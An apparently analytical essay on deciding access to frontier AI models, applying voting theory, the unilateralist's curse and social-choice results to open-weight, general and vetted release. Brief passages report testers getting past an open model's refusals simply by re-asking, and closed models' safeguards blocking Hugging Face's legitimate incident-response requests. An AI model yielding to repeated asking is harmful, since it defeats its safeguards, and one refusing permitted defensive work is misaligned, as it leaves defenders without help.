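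*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) works through the factual part for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each successful attempt does. It calculates this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. A final multiplier adjusts for how people get access. It is 1 for a public service (G) and below 1 for gated access (V), but it can exceed 1 for open weights (O) because users can remove the safeguards.

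In an invented example, attackers try to break into hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $20 million. A new model on general access would raise the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which would increase the yearly harm by $25 million to $45 million. The results below use invented multipliers for the other two options.

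| Option | Multiplier | Harm the model adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.2 | $5 million |
| G | 1 | $25 million |
| O | 3 | $75 million |

A limit of $30 million a year would allow V and G but not O, and a limit of $100 million would allow all three. The calculation doesn't determine what the limit should be. It also leaves out the benefits, so it can't be used to choose between V and G under the lower limit.

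Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative, and they rate the evidence on how release conditions affect harm among the weakest they have. But the choice among O, G and V depends on the multipliers that represent this effect. If the multiplier for O were 1.1 instead of 3, O would add $27.5 million and fall within the lower limit. For now, experts would have to estimate such multipliers largely by judgement, so it matters how well they judge as a group.

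### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also gave the classic argument for trusting a group on a yes-or-no question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, he assumed that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. If these assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

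For an odd number *n* of reviewers, the chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *k* is the number of reviewers who are right and "*n* choose *k*" counts the different sets of *k* reviewers. Take three reviewers who are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

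The effect reverses when *p* is below one half. If each reviewer is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, so asking one reviewer would be better. This can happen even with good experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong on a particular class of problem, such as one in which the evidence misleads. A model that works differently from its predecessors could easily present such a problem.

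The theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. It can support using a panel to estimate how many attacks a model would cause, but not to decide how many are acceptable.

### Eleven reviewers and one test

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Reviewers who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if something has influenced them all, such as a test that failed to draw out a model's full hacking ability. If ten reviewers have wrongly cleared the model because of that test, an eleventh who relies on it probably will too.

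*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts the theorem to shared evidence. A larger panel is more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but it can't correct evidence that points the wrong way. As the panel grows, its reliability therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

For example, suppose a test indicates the right answer 70% of the time, and each reviewer interprets it correctly 75% of the time. A single reviewer is right when the test is right and she reads it correctly, or when the test is wrong and she misreads it. That happens with probability (0.7 × 0.75) + (0.3 × 0.25) = 0.6, the same as before.

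| Number of reviewers | Majority right, with independent reviewers | Majority right, with one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

Eleven reviewers who each ran a separate test would do better than 101 who read the same report. In this example, even a unanimous verdict from a huge panel that read the same report would justify only 70% confidence, assuming that dangerous and harmless models were equally common. If the law required 95% confidence that a model was safe, adding more reviewers of that report could never meet the requirement.

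A shared employer causes a similar problem. Colleagues tend to learn the same methods and have the same interest in the outcome, and they may defer to whoever runs the team. Suppose each reviewer would be right 60% of the time alone but adopts the boss's view one time in five. When the boss is wrong, the others are each right only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so a large panel will nearly always be wrong too, and overall it is about as accurate as the boss.

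Discussion among the reviewers can also give them shared information, though it may improve their judgement too. Recording each reviewer's view before they meet is a sensible compromise. Choosing reviewers from different employers and having them design different tests would help more. The classified US benchmarks make that harder, because most outside researchers can't check them for flaws.

### Two majorities that contradict a third

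Even good reviewers can produce a muddled verdict if the decision depends on more than one question. Suppose officials may restrict a model only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards inadequate? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

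Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting.

List and Pettit's theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions and whether both are true. It places three conditions on the method of combining their judgements. Universal domain requires the method to accept every possible set of individual judgements, as long as each person's are complete (covering every proposition) and consistent. Anonymity requires it to treat all members alike. Systematicity requires it to treat all propositions alike, so two propositions that exactly the same people accept must get the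 same collective verdict. They proved that no method meeting these conditions always produces collective judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from its views).

The example of the three reviewers is nearly enough to prove the impossibility result. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Two reviewers accept that the capability is dangerous, two that the safeguards are inadequate, and two that the model does not meet both conditions. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it must say both that neither condition holds and that both do.

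The same contradiction arises in larger panels with an odd number of reviewers. Reviewers can be added in pairs, one answering yes to both questions and the other no to both, so that each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number of reviewers, a tied vote on a single question is enough to cause a contradiction, because the group would have to treat "yes" and "no" alike.

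The theorem is similar to Arrow's, and *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two. One way to avoid the impossibility resembles the restriction to single-peaked preferences. If the reviewers can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting gives consistent results and the group adopts the median reviewer's views. The three reviewers above can't be ordered this way, because reviewer 1 would have to stand between the other two, but she is the only one who wants a restriction.

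A group can also give up anonymity and let a chair resolve contradictions, or give up completeness and require more than a simple majority. With three propositions, accepting only those supported by more than two-thirds of the group guarantees consistency. A panel of 11 would then need eight votes to accept a proposition, and it will reach no verdict on some models. Somebody must decide in advance whether models without a verdict are released.

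### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity by voting on some propositions and deducing the rest. Officials then restrict the model if the reviewers vote on the two premises, but release it if they vote only on the conclusion.

The jury theorem helps to compare these methods. Suppose each reviewer answers each premise correctly with probability 0.6, and all their errors are independent.

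| Chance that the panel restricts | 3 reviewers | 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, by a vote on the premises | 42% | 57% |
| The same model, by a vote on the conclusion | 30% | 17% |
| A dangerous model with adequate safeguards, by a vote on the premises | 23% | 19% |
| The same model, by a vote on the conclusion | 15% | 3% |

When a model needs restricting, a reviewer who votes on the conclusion gets it right only if she answers yes to both premises, which happens 36% of the time. Because this is below one half, adding reviewers makes the panel less likely to restrict such a model. Voting on the premises catches far more of the models that need restricting, but also restricts more models that have good safeguards. Better reviewers narrow the gap but don't remove the trade-off. Which method is preferable depends partly on which error does more damage,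 and that is a value judgement.

A vote on the premises also produces reasons that a developer can answer. If reviewers judge its safeguards inadequate, a company can fix them and ask for another review, whereas it would learn very little from a bare vote to restrict the model. But voting on premises gives reviewers a motive to misreport their views. If reviewer 2 claims that the capability is harmless, the first premise fails by two votes to one and the model is released, as she thinks it should be.

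The outcome can also depend on which premises are chosen. List and Pettit describe three workers who each oppose giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, although a majority of them accepts each of the three premises that would justify it. If access officials add a third condition, such as that no milder measure would work, a panel voting on premises could restrict a model even though every reviewer opposes the restriction. List and Pettit also note that people often disagree about which propositions should be the premises, so whoever writes the questions has some of the same power as a chair who sets the order of votes.

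For most access decisions, a vote on the premises is probably better. People can challenge its reasons, and a mistaken restriction is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release, especially if the choice is O. Officials should publish the premises before the review begins and reconsider any result that most reviewers reject.

### How developers justify their releases

Developers do most of this reasoning themselves, in documents they call safety frameworks. These usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines such a threshold as the level at which access would "significantly enhance" someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. People still have to decide how much enhancement is significant, even though a test can measure the ability.

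According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect from a model, while OpenAI's two thresholds depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category from the policy it adopted in February 2026, so it apparently had no cyber threshold of its own when it limited access to Mythos Preview two months later.

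Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because words such as "severe" or "acceptable" had no measurable meaning. Many frameworks also left unclear who made the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Even if a company is more careful in practice, outsiders can't hold it to standards it hasn't written down.

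Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Two common types match the two premises above. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, they claim that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability. In the earlier table, reviewer 3 accepts the first argument and reviewer 2 accepts the second, so a majority would release the model even though a majority rejects each argument for releasing it.

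A safety case written for one setting may not cover another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case that Google made for using a model internally, and notes that it didn't cover customers' use. Customers who build the model into their own products have to devise their own controls and show that these work. An inability argument would be more useful to them because it doesn't depend on anyone's monitoring. Access rules have the same problem, since a control argument for V may rest on the developer's power to close accounts, which the developer loses if it chooses O.

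*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases should consider a system's capabilities throughout its life, which would mean reopening the argument when users find new ways to apply a model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that a neat argument about known hazards can create false confidence when many hazards are still unknown. A safety case shouldn't count as proof of safety, but it is still better than a bare announcement of release because a critic can attack its weakest step.

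### Elected bodies set the limit and experts apply it

An editorial from *The Economist*, carried by Mint, proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and then leave technical specialists to evaluate the models. It was a response to the improvised export controls of June 2026 and the bargaining between officials and companies.

This division has several advantages. The public bears the risk, so its representatives have a better claim than a developer to decide how much of it to accept. Specialists are much better placed to judge whether a safeguard will work. And if the limit is set before the model exists, officials can't easily tighten it for a company they dislike or relax it for one they favour. With such a limit in place, Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about a measurement in the June dispute.

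In other industries, companies already don't set their own risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These precedents show that companies needn't choose their own limits, but they are weaker evidence that elected politicians can choose good ones, because the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the aviation limit, is an agency and not a legislature.

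California and New York have made a start on AI by defining a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A full statement of tolerance would also give a probability, since a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster is very different from a one-in-a-million chance. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on capability. Those would be easier to test, but a rule based on capability alone would not state how much harm is tolerated.

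Critics can object that judgements of risk are harder to separate from preferences than they seem, because experts make value judgements throughout their work. Anterola and colleagues' baseline for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. A measure in dollars also gives little weight to a clinic that loses patients' trust but not much money. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises people who set thresholds to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. This advice may well be right, but it treats a missed danger as worse than a needless restriction, and a hospital waiting for a defensive tool might disagree.

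The choice of baseline can matter even more. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers who judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, sometimes including their competitors' models. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the existing level of risk by up to 5%. After ten releases, the risk can be 63% higher even though every release followed the rule.

The best reply is that elected bodies can settle many of these choices too. Besides a limit, a legislature can specify which harms count, which baseline to use, and how many needless restrictions it would accept to avoid one dangerous release. It can't foresee every choice, but it can require experts to disclose the ones they make and recalculate the result under reasonable alternatives. If O stays within the limit under every plausible multiplier, the experts' values hardly matter. If O passes with a multiplier of 1.1 but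 fails with 3, the experts should report that and return the decision to officials the public can vote out.

This reply works better for cyberattacks, where experts can at least attempt the calculation, than for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold, so a precise legal limit would appear to constrain the experts while leaving nearly everything to their discretion. A legislature could still decide what happens when experts can't tell whether a model is within the limit. It might allow V and forbid O until there is better evidence.

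## What happens when one party can release or block a model alone?

A vote or an expert review settles an access dispute only if everyone waits for the result and accepts it. But a developer that has trained a model can publish the weights without asking anyone, and in June a single directive from a government bureau closed two models worldwide. Powers like these cause predictable mistakes, even when their holders mean well and judge risk fairly accurately.

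### The most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who thinks most highly of it decides for the rest, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated it.

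In their model, releasing something has a true value to the world that nobody knows. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and she releases if her estimate is above zero. Suppose that publishing a certain model's weights (O) would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer then releases by mistake whenever her error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. If *p* is that probability and *N* developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases is

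*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each of the ten developers would make the right decision 84% of the time, but the harmful model would probably still be released. In the jury theorem, extra people help because individual errors tend to cancel in a majority vote. Extra developers make a wrong release more likely because only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of ten estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of two.

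The figures hold only if the developers all want the common good, their errors are independent and unbiased, none of them considers why the others are holding back, and a release has the same value whoever makes it. Self-interest would usually make mistaken releases more likely, because a developer that expects publicity or customers will release on a lower estimate of that value. The curse matters much less when the harm is obvious. If the true value were −3, a single developer would release by mistake about 0.14% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten would do so would be 1.3%.

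### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward unilateral action. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest safeguard is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. OpenAI and Anthropic recently did something like this after each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Neither published its methods. But this works only among parties who know about one another, and two separate discoveries suggest that a third laboratory could make the same discovery and consult nobody. People can also still disagree after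 seeing the same evidence.

A developer who can't talk to the others can still correct her estimate of a release's value. The idea comes from auctions, which are also the starting point of *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016). The winner of an auction has often paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. In the same way, a developer should ask what a release would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against it.

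Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a developer should be when the true values of possible releases follow a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread as the errors in developers' estimates. With two developers, each should release a model only if her estimate of its value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four developers, this threshold cuts the chance that someone releases a model worth −1 from 50% to 9%. However, a model worth +1 would stay unreleased about 6% of the time, whereas without the threshold somebody would almost certainly release it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could make this correction in practice, since the values and error distributions are rarely known in real decisions.

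The remaining way is for developers to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought." They could follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote. With five developers voting on the −1 model, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58% to 3%. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to predict its result. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, but it would leave a single developer's 16% chance of error.

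In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. Those researchers could identify one another and meet in one place, which is much harder for AI developers in competing companies and countries.

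A vote among developers also has a problem with who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties can't take a risky step because they judged it a bad idea and never built the means to take it. If ten laboratories consider training a model that is good at attacks and the five most worried decide against it, a vote among the other five will lean towards release. Hospitals and other potential targets would have no vote either. A developer that plans to publish whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, because it expects only the others to obey the outcome.

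### When any party can block

The same arithmetic applies if a single party can block a release instead. Suppose releasing a model would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, but any of several parties can block it. Each party has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the release harmful. With five parties, the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. The White House's objection to wider Mythos access worked much like a veto, although it had no legal force. Giving another agency the power to say no as a precaution also adds another chance of blocking a model by mistake.

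Most groups will want something between these extremes. Suppose five reviewers, who have the same error rates and err independently, decide whether to release a model. The table shows how often the group makes each kind of mistake, depending on how many reviewers must approve.

| Approvals needed | Release a harmful model (−1) | Block a beneficial model (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
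| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A simple majority is best if a mistaken release is as bad as a mistaken block and harmful models are as common as beneficial ones. If a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken block, requiring four of the five approvals is better. Requiring all five is worthwhile only if a mistaken release is at least about 150 times as bad. The ratio could be that high for publishing the weights of an extremely dangerous model, but that is hard to believe for general access (G), which the developer can shut down.

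Another drawback of unanimity, which the model leaves out, is that each party can demand something in return for its consent. An agency could refuse to approve a release until the developer promised it more computing capacity, even if the agency thought the release was a good idea.

### What happens if nobody decides?

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as four votes out of five, to change something. This protects the default, which stays in place if the vote falls short. For a new AI model, it isn't obvious what the default is.

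Suppose five reviewers decide whether to release a private model, and any change requires four votes. If only three want to release it, the model stays private. But if the developer releases it before the reviewers meet, and only three want to withdraw it, the model stays public. Two reviewers can therefore keep the model private or keep it public, depending on who acts first. This gives the developer a strong reason to release the model before the review.

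A sensible rule would therefore name the default for each option. For O, the weights could stay unpublished until four of five reviewers approve, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. For G, a simple majority might be enough. Any emergency suspension could end after 30 days unless a majority renewed it, so that one cautious official couldn't keep a useful model closed indefinitely.

The American arrangement in 2026 was nearly the reverse. The June order's review was voluntary, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it did not cover open models. Release was therefore the default even for O.

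### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing passages of English, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It called this a staged release, and used the time to study misuse and consult other researchers.

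Some people outside OpenAI built their own versions of GPT-2 before the company released the full model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built one and planned to publish it. After discussing it with OpenAI and others he decided not to, partly because he didn't want to weaken the habit of being careful with future models. But in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

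Leahy behaved roughly as the principle of conformity recommends, and others released a copy about two months later anyway. This is good evidence that one person's restraint achieves little once enough other people can act. It doesn't show that publication was a mistake, though. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far, so Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right about the model. GPT-2 was much weaker than the models of 2026, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about theirs.

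### How soon do open models catch up?

Copying a frontier model in 2026 costs far more than $50,000, but other developers still reach similar abilities fairly quickly. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured this lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, and also tested them on simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

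The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests and the simulations contain no defenders.

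Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up if its score was not statistically significantly different from the older closed model's. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese developer, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

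| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General capability | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The real gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI may have slightly overstated the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. It also warned that its results could not predict how soon an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview,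 which was an unusually large jump.

A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report on the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before most users receive them. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn those fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Because of the lag, the number of developers able to release a given level of capability keeps growing. If only one developer can make a mistaken release in January but five can by July, the chance of a mistaken release rises from 16% to 58%, even if each developer's judgement stays the same. Choosing vetted access (V) for a new model therefore mostly delays wider access to its capabilities. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, but a rural hospital left off the access list gains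 little from it.

### "Others will release it anyway"

Developers who want to publish a model often argue that somebody else soon will. The lag figures show that this is often true. But if another laboratory will publish an equally capable model in six months, publishing now brings both the harm and the benefits forward by six months, so it's still better to wait if the harm during that time would outweigh the benefits. The argument makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is right. It can also be self-fulfilling, because five developers who each expect the others to publish may all do so, even if none would have gone first.

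Some developers of open models briefly delay release. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that in August Z.ai delayed the model's public release by about two weeks for more security checks and planned to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to approved users at first. Such a limit is hard to maintain once the weights are public. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

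### Do developers make the same mistakes?

The 58% figure assumes that errors are independent, but developers run many of the same tests, so they can all be wrong together. If they all made the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16% regardless of the number of developers. The true chance is probably between 16% and 58%. The second column below assumes that half the variation in each developer's error comes from a source they all share.

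| Outcome for the −1 model | Independent errors | Half the variation shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five releases it | 58% | 41% |
| At least one of ten releases it | 82% | 54% |
| A majority of five votes to release it | 3% | 11% |

Shared errors therefore make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also make voting, the main remedy, less effective. A vote among five developers still cuts the risk, but by a factor of about four instead of nearly 20.

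### The cost of waiting

Delay leaves some people without protection. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* criticises the release of the most capable American cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations, because nobody drawing up such a list can predict whom attackers will target next. It also argues that restrictions have moved the leading open models to China without reducing attacks.

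When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it asked leading closed models for help in responding, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The company then used one of Z.ai's open GLM models. This shows that open weights can help a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because vetted access with fewer refusals could have met the same need. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

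@IT also reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety checks towards commerce. An outsider who sees a six-month delay can't easily tell whether safety or commerce is behind it.

A broader objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances began with people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly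 Good* emphasizes their admission about past advances.

That reply is plausible, but it makes the case for conformity depend on how much pressure already exists against acting alone. Commercial AI developers face strong pressure to act alone, since releasing first brings customers and prestige. A whistleblower who risks prison is in almost the opposite position, so Ellsberg's example does little to justify a company publishing weights over everyone else's objections.

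### Two states and one licence

A party may also claim a veto as a right, whether or not it improves the decision. A state might insist that nobody place a dangerous model on its territory without its consent. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen proved that even two small rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences.

Suppose a developer can license a model to the cautious state C, to the eager state E, or to nobody (N), but not to both states. Both states run their power grids on the same software, which C's engineers maintain. C would prefer that nobody had the model, because a thief could steal even a well-guarded copy, but it trusts its own guards more than E's, so it ranks N>C>E. E wants someone to use the model to find the flaws in the software. It would prefer C to do this, since C's engineers know the code and E would get the repairs without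 having to guard the model. But E would rather do the work itself than leave the flaws in place, so it ranks C>E>N.

Now let each state decide whether it receives the licence, and respect any preference that both states share.

| Comparison | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C or N | C's right to refuse | N above C |
| E or N | E's right to accept | E above N |
| C or E | Both states prefer C | C above E |

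N ranks above C, C above E, and E above N, so any choice the developer makes violates either a state's right or a preference that both states share.

Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always avoid cycles if it accepts all possible rankings, respects unanimous strict preferences and gives at least two parties each the final say over at least one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't require the independence condition.

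The proof has three cases. If both parties control the same pair, their rankings conflict whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share one option, the licence example produces a cycle. If their pairs share no options, suppose the first party controls A against B and the second controls X against Y. The first ranks Y>A>B>X and the second ranks B>X>Y>A. The first party's right puts A above B, and the second's puts X above Y. Both prefer B to X and Y to A, so the collective ranking is the cycle A>B>X>Y>A.

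Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights don't belong in a collective ranking. People exercise their rights first, and any collective choice is limited to the options that remain. C would refuse the licence, which removes that option, and E would then accept it. This avoids the cycle, but E gets the licence even though both states would rather C had it. Something similar would happen if the developer offered the licence to each state in turn and C ignored the consequences of refusing.

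Allan Gibbard suggested in the same year that people can waive their rights. C has a good reason to waive its right to refuse the licence, because if it refuses, the licence goes to E, which is C's worst outcome. So C accepts the licence, an outcome both states prefer to E having it. This seems the more sensible result, although it requires C to predict correctly what E will do.

Another response is to ignore preferences about other people's business. In Sen's original example, a prudish man and a lewd one disagree about which of them, if either, should read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Their wishes about each other's reading look like meddling, and Sen later suggested that a shared preference need not always prevail if it rests on such wishes. This response works less well for AI models. C worries that criminals could steal E's copy and attack C's hospitals, so E's access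 is C's business too. It would be more reasonable to question whether E should have the right to accept such a model alone.

The two states could also agree that C will use the licence and E will give up its claim. Sen objected that the parties would be tempted to break such agreements and that enforcing them could be intrusive, since somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading the book. C has this temptation because, once E has given up its claim, C can leave the model unused and get almost what it wanted most. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see whether C is using it, and the contract could transfer the licence to E after 90 days without use.

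## How should limited places in a vetted programme be divided?

The licence in the last example could go to only one of the two states. A vetted programme has more places to give out, but it may still have fewer places than qualified applicants. Somebody then has to choose among defenders who would all use the model well.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose members

Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are American, and all but the Linux Foundation are companies. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name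 them or explain how it chose them. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Everyone else apparently had to know whom to ask. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic.

On 2 June, after the dispute with the White House over 70 extra members, Anthropic announced about 150 new members. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This time the company gave something close to a criterion. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't name the new members or their countries, or explain how it made the estimates.

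In October, Anthropic let any security team apply for access to its best models. In early December, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described three tiers, each with fewer safeguards than the one before.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
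| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

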